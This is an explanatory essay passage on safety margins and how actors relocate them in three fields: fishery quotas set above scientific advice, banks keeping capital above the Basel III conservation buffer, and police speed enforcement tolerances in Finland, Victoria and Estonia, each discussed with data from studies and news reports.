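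If the overfishing limit is 10,000 tonnes with a σ of 0.3, a council that accepts a 40% chance of overfishing gets an acceptable catch of about 9,270 tonnes. If it accepts only a 5% chance, it gets about 6,100. A year of overfishing is less harmful than a stock that can't replace itself, so a higher tolerance may be reasonable. Councils can still be lax, but only by openly adopting a high tolerance for risk.

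The rules for the Pacific islands in the Code of Federal Regulations also provide for adjusting the next catch limit when boats have exceeded the last one. This suits a hazard that builds up from year to year. Federal officials there may set a catch target below the limit and act once the catch reaches it. When the catch exceeds the overfishing limit, the authorities often have to restrict or stop fishing for the rest of the year.

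In the EU, by contrast, politicians choose the quota after seeing the catch that scientists advise. The European Commission proposes quotas and the member states' ministers decide, as ClientEarth's *Linking the law to biological reference points used in scientific advice* explains. For shared stocks, they also have to negotiate with countries such as Norway and the UK. Ministers can add 10% to the advised catch without having to state what risk they are accepting.

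The Commission's proposals for 2027 include one quota below the largest sustainable catch and another above it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes sharp reductions in catches for vulnerable fish stocks by 2027*. The Commission wants to cut the quota for sole in the Bay of Biscay by 15%, because the 9% cut that the standard rate implies may not let the stock recover. It proposes a 20% cut for southern hake, the most that the EU's plan allows in one year, which would bring the quota closer to the sustainable level but not down to it.

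### Whether fleets fish up to the quota

ICES has published the advice, quota and landings for northern hake since 1987. In the nine years between 1988 and 1998 for which it advised a tonnage, ministers set the quota 10 to 78% above the advice. For much of that decade the quota didn't limit landings. In 1998 the quota was 59,100 tonnes, but boats landed only 35,060, probably because they couldn't find more fish. The spawning stock was at less than half of Blim.

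By 2000 the quota had fallen to 42,100 tonnes, and boats landed almost exactly that much (42,026 tonnes). The next year ministers cut the quota by nearly half, to 22,600 tonnes, but landings fell by only 13%, to 36,675 tonnes, so fleets were not simply fishing up to whatever limit they were given. Some of the excess may have been legal, because the landings come from a larger area than the quota covers, but this doesn't explain why landings fell so much less than the quota. Landings exceeded the quota again in every year from 2009 to 2015, by between 5 and 59%.

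Landings exclude the fish that crews throw back, many of them dead. Hake boats landed 87,540 tonnes in 2011 and discarded an estimated 14,156 more. A quota on landings gives crews a reason to dump any hake that would put them over the limit. The EU phased in a duty to land unwanted fish from 2015, and ICES now includes discards in the total catch it advises for hake.

The hake recovered all the same. ICES estimates 29,079 tonnes of mature females in 1998 and forecast 110,427 for 2026, although the stock has been declining lately. The more direct reason for the recovery is that boats take a smaller share of the stock. ICES's index of fishing pressure fell from 0.72 in 1995 to an average of 0.21 in 2022–2024. The quotas explain less, because boats exceeded them for years. Ministers also came to follow the advice more closely. From 2017 to 2025 they kept the quota at or below the advice in six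 years out of nine and exceeded it by 5 to 11% in the other three. Boats caught between 63 and 96% of the quota in each year up to 2024, so it no longer limits the fleet as a whole.

The trend is less encouraging in the Celtic Seas. Fishing pressure there has fallen over the past decade, but ICES (2025) calls the overall picture "not positive" because many stocks are producing fewer young.

### How governments bargain the margin away

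Mackerel, blue whiting and herring swim through the waters of several countries. Their governments often accept the total catch that ICES advises but fail to agree on how to divide it. Each then sets its own quota, and together the quotas exceed the total. A country that holds back alone mostly leaves more fish for the others.

According to The Independent's *Mackerel fishing should be cut by 70% to prevent stock collapse*, mackerel quotas since 2010 have averaged 39% above scientific advice. Fishnews' *ИКЕС повысил рекомендации по скумбрии, путассу и сельди* (2026) reports an estimate by the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries, that catches of mackerel, blue whiting and herring exceeded the advice by about 7.5 million tonnes in a decade.

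Three recent cases show how large the excess can be and what ICES advised next. The blue whiting figures come from ICES's *Blue whiting in subareas 1–9, 12, and 14* (2024). The figures for cod on the Faroe Plateau, where a single government is in charge, come from Local.fo's *Extreme cod quota proposal sparks debate over fisheries advice*.

| Stock and year | Advised catch (tonnes) | Estimated catch (tonnes) | Excess | Advice for the next year |
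|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue whiting, 2024 | about 1,530,000 | 1,881,072 | 23% | down 5% |
| Mackerel, 2025 | 576,958 | 755,143 | 31% | down 70% |
| Faroe Plateau cod, 2026 | 6,075 | nearly 11,000 | about 80% | down 91% |

Blue whiting had a large margin. ICES calculated that it would take a catch of about 6.1 million tonnes in 2025 to bring the stock down to Blim, so an extra 350,000 tonnes the year before was well within that margin. Mackerel and cod had no such margin. Overfishing isn't the only cause of their decline, since the cod have also had poor recruitment, and three stocks in the news are not a representative sample. But they fit the expectation that overshooting does the most damage when the margin is already small.

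The countries that fish mackerel did not follow the advice when it dropped to 174,357 tonnes for 2026. The Brussels Times' *Russian overfishing triggers sweeping bans on mackerel vessels in EU, UK waters* reports that Russia gave itself 67,548 tonnes, or 22.5% of the total allowable catch, which implies a total of about 300,000 tonnes, some 70% above the advice. The other members of the regional fisheries commission limited Russian catches in international waters to 1,495 tonnes, and the EU, the UK and Iceland agreed to close their ports to Russian vessels carrying mackerel above that limit. A state can therefore face consequences for exceeding its share, although the states that imposed them here had also been part of a fishery that exceeded the advice for years.

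ICES then doubled its mackerel advice for 2027 to 352,938 tonnes, and Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet* reports that the spawning stock is back above its critical threshold. The commission adopted that figure in November 2026, with Russia voting against, according to Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*. The national quotas will determine whether the catch stays within it. ICES could advise a smaller catch than it thinks safe, to allow for the usual excess, but ministers would soon learn to discount the advice, so the relocation objection seems right about that kind of margin.

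### The cost in forgone catch

Fishermen object that margins make them leave good fish in the sea. On the Faroe Plateau, they report strong catches of cod while ICES advises a catch of 552 tonnes for 2027. Some point out that politicians ignored drastic advice in the past and the cod came back within a year or two. They also warn of "underfishing", in which too many fish compete for too little food.

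Fish do grow more slowly when a stock is crowded, as ICES accepts, and some of its models account for this. But crowding is a poor reason to fish harder when the spawning stock is close to its lower limit. The past recoveries show that the advice can be wrong, which a σ above zero already allows for. A margin against a one-in-twenty event will look unnecessary most of the time.

A strict limit on one species is a more serious problem when boats catch it together with others. Faroese boats often catch cod and haddock in the same nets, and ICES advises a haddock catch of nearly 24,000 tonnes for 2027, up 22%. If the fleet stopped fishing at 552 tonnes of cod, it would probably have to leave much of the haddock uncaught. American fisheries have the same problem, and US law often requires boats to forgo some of the catch from a healthy stock to protect a weak one.

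For a single species, most of the catch given up now can be taken later, because fish left in the sea grow and breed. The hake advice includes a cautious option of 35,102 tonnes for 2026, 36% less than the standard advice. Fishing at that lower rate permanently would reduce the long-term catch by no more than 5%. The dispute is largely about who can afford to wait, because later catches do little to help someone with boat payments due this year.

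More caution may even increase the catch. Albertsen and colleagues simulated nearly 70 stocks over 60 years under several rules for setting catches, and made the relationship between spawning fish and young differ from what the rules assumed. Among the generic approaches, ICES's own rule gave the lowest long-term catches and the highest risk of falling below the limits. Its targets for fishing were often too high and its values of Blim too low, and it did notably better where the 5% condition had forced the fishing rate down. These results come from simulations, and a follow-up workshop raised several concerns about the proposed replacement, including its simpler rules for defining Blim. Still, the results make it hard to argue that ICES is giving up large catches for the sake of safety.

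Reducing the catch also helps much less once the margin is gone. ICES gives the Faroese cod a 50% chance of being back above the limit by 2028 if boats take 552 tonnes, and 55% if they take none. ICES advised no catch of North Sea horse mackerel in 2026, and Baird Maritime's *Stock decline prompts zero catch recommendation for North Sea horse mackerel* reports that even this was not expected to increase the spawning stock by 2027.

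## Capital buffers in banks

Bank regulators created a safety margin that they want banks to use, whereas bridge engineers and fishery scientists hope that nobody will use up theirs. In good years a bank keeps more capital than the minimum, and in a bad year it is supposed to let the extra shrink while it goes on lending. If banks instead treat the top of the margin as the minimum, they may be safe, but they will cut lending in a recession, and the margin was partly meant to prevent such cuts.

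### How the conservation buffer works

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that it doesn't have to repay, mostly money from shareholders and profits it has kept. If a bank has made loans of 100 and owes depositors and other lenders 92, it has 8 of capital. When borrowers default, capital absorbs the loss, and depositors are at risk only once the capital is gone. The hazard line is therefore at zero capital, or somewhat higher because frightened depositors can bring down a bank that still has some.

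Regulators compare a bank's capital with its risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. A loan to a company might count in full, while a loan with a government guarantee might count for almost nothing. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of central banks and supervisors, drew up the Basel III standards after the financial crisis of 2007–09. Basel III requires common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, of at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. It adds a conservation buffer of 2.5% above this minimum, for a total of 7%. The example below leaves out other requirements that real banks face, such as extra capital for large banks.

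A bank with a capital ratio between 4.5% and 7% may keep lending, but it faces automatic limits on dividends, bonuses and the interest on certain bonds. The limits tighten as capital falls. A bank just below 7% may pay out up to 60% of its earnings, while a bank just above 4.5% may pay out nothing. *Macroprudential capital buffers* (Behn, Rancoita and Rodriguez d'Acri, 2020) traces these limits to the financial crisis, when some banks kept paying shareholders although they already expected losses.

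Suppose a bank with 100 of risk-weighted assets makes losses that reduce its capital to 6.5. It is still 2 above the minimum, but it is inside the buffer. It could sell new shares worth 0.5, though few people want to buy bank shares in a crisis. If it is making profits, it could keep them until the gap closes. Or it could escape the limits by cutting its risk-weighted assets by about 7%, to about 92.9, because 6.5 is 7% of that. For a bank that lends to companies, that means about 7 less in loans to make up for a capital shortfall of 0.5. If many banks do this at once, companies that can't renew their loans go bankrupt, and the banks lose more.

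The police at the example bridge ignored small excesses, whereas a bank feels the consequences 2.5 points before it reaches the minimum.

### What banks did in the pandemic

The pandemic was the first major crisis in which economists could see whether banks would use these buffers. Companies suddenly needed cash, banks expected losses, and the European Central Bank (ECB) reminded banks that they were allowed to draw on their buffers. *Caution* (Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues, 2022) studied what banks did, starting with about 30 million loans from the euro area's credit register, which records every bank loan of more than €25,000 to a company. It classed the quarter of its 376 banks with the least room above the buffer, less than about 2.6 percentage points, as close to it.

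A bank might lend less because its customers want to borrow less, so Couaillier and colleagues compared how much different banks changed their lending to the same company between late 2019 and late 2020. Banks close to the buffer lent 3.5% less than the others. These banks also tended to be less profitable and to have more old bad loans, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 76 banks from each group that resembled each other, and the gap grew to 9.2%. It seems safer to conclude that the gap was several percent than to rely on either figure.

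To test the relocation objection, the researchers' most useful check was to match banks by capital ratio, so that the two groups had similar amounts of capital but different requirements. The results hardly changed, so banks seem to have responded to their distance from the regulatory line, and not just to how much capital they had. The researchers ran the same comparison within 2019, before the shock, and found no significant gap.

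The companies could not fully replace the missing loans. Companies that had got more than a quarter of their credit from banks close to the buffer borrowed about 2.5% less than other companies and cut their workforce by about 0.8% relative to them. Government guarantees closed the lending gap. We should expect this if the banks were trying to protect their capital ratios, because a guaranteed loan adds very little to risk-weighted assets. But the guarantees had no measurable effect on job losses.

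Lending rose by 12.4% on average and both groups of banks lent more than before, so the 3.5% reflects a smaller increase rather than a credit crunch. Weak demand for credit, the usual explanation for low lending in a recession, is not very convincing here because demand surged and the comparison was between banks lending to the same company. Demand could still explain part of the gap if companies asked their banks for different amounts. In a more ordinary recession, when companies have little reason to borrow, weak demand would probably explain much more of any fall in lending, and freeing banks to use their buffers would do less to raise lending.

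### Why banks stay out of the buffer

Payout limits are the most obvious deterrent. They matter most for a type of bond called Additional Tier 1 (AT1), which counts as capital because the bank can skip the interest. In a 2022 speech, *Capital and (for a change) Liquidity Buffers*, Victoria Saporta, then at the Bank of England, explained that shareholders who miss a dividend still own a share of the bank's future profits, but AT1 investors never recover a missed payment. She cited a study of 70 large international banks, which found that those with more AT1 and little spare capital defended their capital ratios hardest in the pandemic and lent less, especially to riskier borrowers.

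Banks also worry about how investors will react. A bank that enters its buffer, even with its supervisor's permission, may have to pay more for funding or lose its credit rating, and no bank wants to be the first. Each bank therefore has a reason to cut lending to avoid using its buffer, even if all of them would be better off if none did.

Banks may also be unsure how long they will have to rebuild the buffer. Someone who would have to replace their emergency savings within a year, while still out of work, might prefer not to spend them. In 2020 the ECB tried to address this by promising that banks could operate below the buffer requirement until at least the end of 2022. Some banks could not have used the whole buffer anyway, because the same capital also counted towards other requirements, which they would have broken before the buffer ran out.

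For these reasons, banks keep their own margins above the official one. According to Behn and colleagues, euro-area banks held capital worth 4.9% of risk-weighted assets above their requirements after the authorities eased the rules in 2020. If the example bank kept the same margin, it would aim for capital of 11.9 against a minimum of 4.5. Jewish law has a principle against making one protective rule to protect another, but a bank's board may do so.

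The board reasons like the plant manager who keeps his reactor's output below a dangerous level. Suppose a bank's capital ratio varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the board accepts a 5% chance of falling into the buffer. It will aim for 7 + 1.645 × 1.5, or about 9.5%. If regulators raise the threshold from 7% to 8%, the board will aim for about 10.5%. The private margin stays the same size and moves up with the threshold, as the relocation objection predicts.

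### Goodhart's taxi

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the London School of Economics, foresaw the problem before Basel III existed. *Liquidity Risk Management* (Goodhart, 2007) describes a traveller who reaches a railway station late at night and finds a taxi. The driver refuses to take him because local bylaws require one taxi to be at the station at all times. Goodhart was writing mainly about liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets that a bank needs when depositors want their money. He concluded that "Required liquidity is not true, usable liquidity" and added that required minimum capital isn't fully usable either.

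Banks can't freely use capital that they must hold at all times to absorb losses. The capital conservation buffer is meant to solve this problem by adding a layer above the minimum that banks are allowed to draw down. But a bank that does so faces limits on dividends and bonuses, and investors may suspect that it is in trouble. Banks therefore tend to leave the buffer untouched, so in practice it raises the minimum instead of providing capital they can use.

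Goodhart preferred supervisors to apply principles at their discretion. If there had to be fixed ratios, he wanted a ladder of sanctions that became tougher as a bank fell further below them, because a minimum without such a ladder makes both leniency and credit crunches more likely. Basel III's payout limits follow this design, and banks responded by avoiding even the mildest limits. Gradual penalties may not make a buffer easier to use if investors treat the mildest sanction as a sign of serious trouble.

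The comparison fits liquidity better than capital. A taxi that never leaves the station is useless to travellers, but capital protects depositors without anyone deciding to use it. If the example bank loses another 3, its capital falls from 6.5 to 3.5 and depositors lose nothing. The bank is now below the minimum, but its required capital has absorbed part of the loss.

### The case that the buffers worked

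Basel III's buffers have two purposes. One is to protect against insolvency, and the objection applies mainly to the other. A buffer protects against insolvency in the same way that a safety margin protects a bridge. Banks that refuse to let their common equity fall below 7% of risk-weighted assets are further from failure than banks that stop at 4.5%, and the margins they add themselves take them further still. The common equity ratio of euro-area banks rose from 13.4% in 2016 to 14.6% in early 2020, while regulators were phasing in the buffers. Couaillier and colleagues themselves credit the buffers with raising capital in good times and so improving solvency.

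Fear of the payout limits discouraged banks from using the buffer in the pandemic, but it had probably also led them to build up more capital beforehand. In the study that Saporta cited, banks with little spare capital and the most to fear from the limits built up larger surpluses than their peers when regulators introduced the limits. If a regulator abolished the limits to make the buffer easier to use, banks might hold a smaller buffer.

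However, the pandemic doesn't show how well this protection works. Saporta notes that most banks never needed their buffers because governments and central banks gave so much support. The buffers may well have been large enough to absorb the losses that would have occurred without that support, but those losses never happened.

The buffer looks much less successful as a way to keep credit flowing in a recession. This purpose conflicts somewhat with absorbing losses, because a bank that keeps lending in a crisis has less capital per loan to cover later losses. Behn and colleagues point out that the conflict may be smaller for the banking system as a whole. If all banks keep lending, fewer companies fail and losses are smaller. But a single bank that keeps lending takes on all the extra risk and gets only a small part of this benefit.

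### Buffers that the authority releases

Saporta distinguishes a usable buffer, which a bank may draw on while operating normally, from a releasable one, which the authority can temporarily reduce or remove. When she spoke, the only releasable buffer in the Basel framework was the countercyclical buffer, which authorities can raise in a boom and lower in a downturn.

Suppose 1.5 points of the example bank's 2.5-point buffer were releasable. In the crisis, the authority lowers the threshold from 7% to 5.5%. The bank with 6.5 of capital is now one point above the threshold and faces no limits on payouts. It could expand its risk-weighted assets to 118 without triggering those limits, whereas before the release it had to shrink them to 93.

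Moving the line down helps the authority here because banks like to keep a certain distance from whatever line is in force, so they can lend more without coming any closer to it. Saporta says releases in the pandemic supported lending, even by banks in no danger of entering their other buffers. But a release creates no capital, so if the bank expands to 118, it can lose only about 1.2 before it reaches the minimum, compared with 2 before it expanded.

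An authority can also release a buffer only if banks have already built it up. When the pandemic began, many euro-area countries had set the countercyclical buffer at zero, though they could still lower some other requirements. A buffer that starts at zero depends on officials raising it during a boom, when doing so is unpopular. The Bank of England now keeps its countercyclical buffer at 2% in normal times so that it has something to release.

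Banks could also use released capital to pay dividends. Saporta proposed temporary payout limits for all banks, whatever their capital ratios. This would keep the money in the banks. It would also reduce the stigma, because investors learn nothing about a particular bank from a limit that applies to all of them.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the ECB's Governing Council endorsed a plan to merge the EU's many buffers into two, one that authorities can release and one that they can't. Under the plan, set out in the ECB's *Simplification of the European prudential regulatory, supervisory and reporting framework* (2025), the countercyclical buffer would become part of the releasable buffer and the conservation buffer part of the non-releasable one. Banks would have simpler rules but much the same reasons to avoid drawing on the non-releasable buffer. The plan is only a recommendation,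 which the ECB passed to the European Commission.

In July 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee called for a single buffer that regulators could release in a crisis and that banks could use without automatic payout limits, as Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA publishes statement on enhancing the usability and releasability of capital buffers* (2026) reports. The Basel standards govern international banks, and Zawya's *Bank of England sets out plan to ease bank leverage rules* reports that the committee thinks a single buffer would need international support. It also reports that the first changes affect only large, mainly domestic banks such as Lloyds and NatWest.

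The Bank's regulatory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority, is consulting on those changes from November 2026 to February 2027. It proposes to cut the extra buffer for these banks, to zero if necessary, when a shock hits the whole system. This would lower the threshold for payout limits without changing the buffers in normal times, according to Seers in *BoE proposes changes to improve bank capital buffer usability*.

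The Bank is also reducing requirements in good times, which is a different policy, although both leave banks freer to lend. In December 2025 it lowered its benchmark for the whole system's Tier 1 capital (common equity plus AT1) from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. In November 2026 it announced a cut in requirements of 0.3 percentage points for major banks overall and 0.6 for the largest UK-focused ones. According to The Standard's *Bank of England to cut capital requirements for UK-focused lenders*, banks had complained that overlapping rules counted the same risks several times. If they are right, the cut removes a margin that protected nobody, but otherwise the banks have negotiated away part of a useful one, which a releasable buffer will not restore.

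Regulators face a similar choice over how quickly banks must rebuild the buffer. Financial News' *PRA proposes power to cut O-SII bank buffer rates to zero in a shock* (2026) reports that, under the UK proposal, banks would have several years to restore the released buffer, with 12 months' notice of each stage. A slow schedule makes banks more willing to lend after a release, because they don't have to start rebuilding capital immediately. But it also leaves the authority with less to release if a second shock comes two years after the first.

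## Speed limits, enforcement tolerances and drink-drive limits

Banks stay well clear of the line at which regulators act, but many drivers exceed the posted limit and keep just below the speed at which police start issuing fines. Kallberg reported in *What can Estonia learn from the Finnish Experience* (2010) that those two speeds used to be 15 to 20 km/h apart in Finland. A driver who knew this could treat an 80 km/h limit as a limit of 95.

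### Where the danger begins on a road

The hazard line on the example bridge was the weight at which something breaks, but speed has no such point. Kloeden, McLean and Glonek (2002) reanalysed speed data from Australian 60 km/h zones and found that the risk of an injury crash roughly doubles with each extra 5 km/h, so a driver at 75 km/h has about eight times the risk of one at 60.

The authorities therefore have to choose the hazard line on a road, which is the speed at which the risk becomes more than they will accept. This changes the relocation objection in two ways. Driving at the limit carries a risk that driving more slowly would reduce, whereas the haulier could load to the limit without harm. But a lower limit reduces harm to the extent that drivers slow down, even if they still drive right up to it.

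It also makes small excesses matter more than they seem to. Suppose that for every driver who does 75 in a 60 zone, twenty do 65. If a driver at 60 has one unit of risk, each of the twenty adds one unit and the fast driver adds seven, so the twenty together add nearly three times as much risk as the fast driver. Auditor General Victoria's *Making travel safer* (2006), an audit of speed enforcement in the Australian state, uses this kind of argument to defend fines for drivers only slightly over the limit.

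### Why the police allow a tolerance

Police forces rarely fine everyone who is over the limit, partly because instruments are imprecise. In Estonia, until July 2026, mobile speed cameras were set to ignore the first 3 km/h over the limit, and the police allowed another 4 km/h for measurement error. On a 90 km/h road, fines therefore began at 97 km/h, according to ERR News' *Police to relax speed camera fine threshold*.

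Fairness is another reason for a tolerance, since a driver can drift a little over the limit in a moment of inattention. A tolerance also reduces paperwork. Estonia has about 1.4 million people, and its automated cameras lead to some 300,000 speeding tickets a year, according to ERR News' *Estonian police relax mobile speed camera fine threshold*.

Police officers add a tolerance of their own, so the speed at which drivers in Victoria were fined depended on whether a camera or an officer caught them. Victoria reduced its official threshold in 2002. A camera applies a new threshold as soon as someone programs it, but the police had trouble getting some officers to act on low-level speeding. In 2005, 53% of camera fines were for less than 10 km/h over the limit, compared with 16% of the fines officers issued on the spot.

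Drivers learn the speed at which fines begin from their own tickets, friends and the news, but they may get it wrong. Queensland lowered its threshold twice in 2013, and Vanessa Bowden, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, doubts that people there know what it is. *Strictly enforcing the speed limit may make drivers worse* (2017) quotes her as suggesting that more consistency might help.

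A tolerance for accidental speeding works only as long as drivers don't plan on using it. On a road with an 80 km/h limit and a 15 km/h tolerance, a driver who aims for 80 and drifts up to 85 is within the tolerance. If he knows about the tolerance and aims for 95, the same lapse takes him over it. The police then either fine him for the kind of lapse the tolerance was meant to excuse or increase the tolerance.

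### Finland's stricter cameras

Finnish researchers tested the effect of removing most of the enforcement tolerance. A 43 km stretch of two-lane rural road, with limits of 60, 80 or 100 km/h, had had 13 fixed speed cameras since 2003. In September 2007 the police lowered the cameras' threshold from about 20 km/h over the limit to 4 km/h over, and told the public. In *Effects of reduced threshold of automated speed enforcement on speed and safety*, Luoma, Rajamäki and Malmivuo (2012) compared speeds before and after the change with those on a control road.

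Mean speed fell by 2.5 km/h, the standard deviation of speeds by 1.1 km/h, and the share of vehicles over the limit by 11.8 percentage points. Kallberg describes the last change as a halving, which implies that roughly 24% of vehicles were speeding before and 12% afterwards.

The enforcement threshold fell by 16 km/h, and the average speed fell by less than a sixth of that. This is what we should expect if about three-quarters of drivers were already within the limit and so weren't using the tolerance. But the speeders can hardly account for the whole change. To do so, they would have had to slow by more than 10 km/h on average, and most of them weren't going that far over the limit. Some law-abiding drivers probably slowed too, perhaps because they were stuck behind former speeders or wanted a margin of their own, as banks do.

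Speeds fell by 3.3 to 3.6 km/h over a 6.5 km section, more than at the cameras themselves, so drivers were not simply braking for the cameras. The number of offences that the police had to process did not rise, although the threshold was only a fifth of what it had been. A wide tolerance may therefore save the police very little paperwork, at least where they warn drivers before narrowing it.

The experiment measured speed, not crashes. The audit from Victoria cites a review of 98 studies in which a 5% fall in average speed typically went with about 10% fewer casualty crashes and 21% fewer deaths. If traffic on the Finnish road averaged 80 km/h, a fall of 2.5 km/h would by the same relationship mean about 6% fewer casualty crashes and 14% fewer deaths. It would also add one minute to the 43 km drive. The experiment covered only one road and can't separate the effect of the threshold from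 that of the publicity. The second limitation seems minor, since drivers can't respond to a threshold they haven't heard of.

Finland set uniform national thresholds in 2009, with a written notice for driving 6 to 10 km/h over the limit and a financial penalty from 11 km/h over. In his early report on the change, Kallberg says that drivers seemed to know about it and that some took it into account.

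### Victoria's package

Victoria offers evidence on crashes, but the state changed so many things at once that nobody can say which of them worked. Between December 2000 and July 2002 it made its mobile cameras harder to spot, ran them for about 50% more hours and lowered the speed at which they triggered a fine, removing a former tolerance of 9 km/h in stages. In the same period it cut the default urban limit from 60 to 50 km/h, restructured its penalties and advertised heavily against low-level speeding.

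D'Elia, Newstead and Cameron (2007), in *Overall impact during 2001-2004 of Victorian speed-related package*, estimated that the package reduced casualty crashes by 3.8% overall. The reduction seems to have grown as the measures took effect. In the second half of 2004, casualty crashes were 10% lower than the researchers would have expected without the package, and fatal crashes were 27% lower (136 instead of 186), though the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in fatal crashes is wide, from 6% to 48%.

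Bobevski, Hosking and colleagues (2007), in *Generalised linear modelling of crashes and injury severity*, tried to separate the effects of camera hours, television advertising and the lower enforcement threshold. They found good evidence for the first two but concluded that the effect of the lower threshold was "unknown at this stage". Their model used monthly crash totals, and the threshold was lowered in steps over a few months during an advertising campaign, which makes its effect hard to distinguish in those totals.

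Measured speeds provide some further evidence. The share of drivers whom mobile cameras caught at more than 10 km/h over the limit fell from 2.4% in 2001 to 1.1% in 2005. In 2005, average speeds in Melbourne's 60 and 70 km/h zones were below the limit for the first time. On country roads with limits of 100 and 110 km/h, where there was less enforcement, the speed that 15% of drivers exceeded stayed about 5 km/h over the limit throughout.

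Deaths followed the same pattern, falling by around 40% in Melbourne's slower zones and much less elsewhere. These zones were the most heavily policed, but the new 50 km/h limit also applied there, so either the policing or the new limit could explain the larger fall.

### How far speeds follow a limit

Changing the posted speed limit is different from changing the speed at which fines begin, and there is much more evidence about posted limits. A common rule of thumb is that lowering the limit by 10 km/h reduces average speed by 3 to 4 km/h if nothing else changes. RoSPA (the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, a British charity) takes this rule from an OECD review.

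Musicant, Bar-Gera and Schechtman (2016), in *Impact of Speed Limit Change on Driving Speed and Road Safety*, analysed 108 research results from roads between towns. Where authorities cut the limit by an average of 18%, mean speed fell by 7%. Where they raised it by an average of 17%, mean speed rose by 4%.

Edinburgh's council introduced 20 mph limits on city streets between 2016 and 2018, mostly replacing 30 mph limits. *Evaluating the citywide Edinburgh 20mph speed limit intervention effects on traffic speed* compared speeds on 66 streets before the change and a year after it, and found that mean speed had fallen by only 1.34 mph.

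| Change | Size | Change in mean speed | Speed change as share of the limit or threshold change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish cameras' threshold lowered | 16 km/h | −2.5 km/h | 16% |
| Limits lowered, roads between towns | 18% | −7% | 39% |
| Limits raised, roads between towns | 17% | +4% | 24% |
| Edinburgh's limits lowered | mostly 10 mph | −1.34 mph | about 13% |

If every driver always drove exactly at the limit, the last column would show 100% throughout. Average speeds do move in the same direction as the limit, but they change by much less than the limit does.

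Some of the gap comes from drivers whom the old limit was not slowing. Judging by the Edinburgh figures, traffic averaged about 23.5 mph before the change, well under the 30 mph limit, because of junctions, parked cars and other traffic. Speeds fell more on the faster roads, where the old limit had been slowing more drivers.

When a speed limit is cut, average speed typically falls by less than the limit does, so some drivers break the law by more than they used to. On a road with a limit of 100 km/h and an average speed of 98, the typical cut that Musicant and colleagues found would lower the limit to 82 but the average speed only to 91. The average driver would go from 2 km/h under the limit to 9 over it. A government that assumed everybody would obey the new limit therefore has a much smaller safety margin than it thinks.

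It still gets a good deal of safety. Musicant and colleagues relate speed to accidents with a formula known as the power model:

**accidents after ÷ accidents before = (mean speed after ÷ mean speed before)^p**

For lower limits they estimate *p* at 2.81. A 7% fall in speed then multiplies accidents by 0.93^2.81, or about 0.82, which is an 18% reduction. The limit also fell by 18%, so accidents fell roughly in proportion to the limit even though speeds fell by only 7%, because small changes in speed have a large effect on safety.

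In the same figures, average speed rises when a limit is raised, though by less than the limit does. This counts against the popular argument that limits should be raised because everyone already drives at the higher speed and the law should recognise it, since average speed would not change if that were true. The estimated effect on accidents is again close to proportional, but studies of raised limits disagree a lot about its size.

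### Estonia raises its threshold

On 1 July 2026 Estonia raised the threshold for its eight mobile speed cameras from 3 to 6 km/h over the limit. Three members of parliament had wanted the police to put warning signs in front of these cameras. The police objected and suggested the higher threshold instead, according to ERR News' *Police propose higher speeding threshold instead of mobile speed camera warning signs*. Parliament passed the law on signs anyway, and the police still raised the threshold. The signs became compulsory on 1 August. Fixed cameras still allow only 3 km/h over the limit.

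Taavi Kirss, who heads traffic enforcement, gave the main argument for the change. Nearly half the violations the cameras recorded were in the lowest category, and he thought these were more often lapses than deliberate speeding. The police wanted to concentrate on dangerous drivers and win more trust from everyone else. Kaas, in *Estonia needs tougher punishments for serial offenders, not mishaps*, adds that cameras record speeding regardless of the reason for it.

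Indrek Sirk, a lawyer, thinks the change amounts to telling the whole country that a certain amount of speeding is fine. He also worries, in Logistikauudised's *Halvemat asja olla ei saa*, that speeds will differ more if some drivers use the new allowance and others keep to the limit. The Finnish experiment gives this worry some support, because a stricter threshold there brought speeds closer together.

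The argument that half the tickets were for small excesses is weaker than it looks. Fewer people drive at each higher speed, so wherever fines begin, many tickets will go to drivers just above that point. If half of all violations lie in the first 3 km/h above a threshold of 3, then perhaps half of the remainder lie in the first 3 km/h above a threshold of 6, and someone can make the same case for a threshold of 9. A county makes the same mistake in the other direction if it lowers a bridge's limit every time trucks cluster at it.

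Dago Antov, a traffic researcher at Tallinn University of Technology, expected the change to raise average speeds by perhaps 1 or 2 km/h, and did not think this very serious. He based his estimate on the rule of thumb about signs, which strictly gives about 1 km/h. The Finnish result suggests only half that. But according to RoSPA, a 5% rise in mean speed leads to about 20% more fatal crashes, so even a 1 km/h rise on a 90 km/h road would mean around 4% more. The change affects only eight cameras, so there may be few roads where speeds rise that much.

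Mobile cameras issued 2,939 fines in September 2026, compared with 26,228 a year earlier. According to ERR News' *New enforcement threshold and warning signs cut speed trap fines*, the higher threshold nearly halved the number of violations and the signs roughly halved it again. Together, those effects would leave about a quarter of the earlier total, but fines fell to about a ninth, so other things must have contributed. ERR News' *Warnings before mobile traffic cameras reduced fines by 90 percent* mentions that two fewer cameras were running and operators spent part of their time putting up signs.

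We can learn almost nothing from these numbers about how people drive. If half of the tickets were for less than 6 km/h over the limit, the new threshold would halve the number of tickets even if no driver changed speed. Igor Taro, the interior minister, also said that fewer fines do not mean fewer violations.

Now that signs warn drivers of mobile cameras, the effective limit applies for only a few hundred metres at a time. In ERR News' *PPA to change mobile speed camera tactics following new warning sign rules*, Kirss says that speeding falls where a camera and its sign are standing and rises again once they have gone. One remedy is section control, in which cameras at both ends of a stretch of road measure each car's average speed, so braking at the camera doesn't help. *Speed and Speeding* (2026), a European report, singles it out as a particularly effective kind of enforcement.

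### Whether strict limits distract drivers

A driver who can be fined for every extra kilometre per hour may spend more time looking at the speedometer and less at the road. Bowden, Loft and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator in *Lowering thresholds for speed limit enforcement impairs peripheral object detection* (2017). They told 84 young adults that they could be fined for going 1, 6 or 11 km/h over a limit of 50. The participants also had to respond to small red dots at the edge of their vision as they drove. Those with the 1 km/h threshold were less likely to notice the dots and rated the driving as more demanding.

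Bowden attributes the effect to drivers watching their speed, which uses up attention that would otherwise go to their surroundings. She and her colleagues think the effect could be larger on real roads, where other traffic pressures drivers to go at or above the limit.

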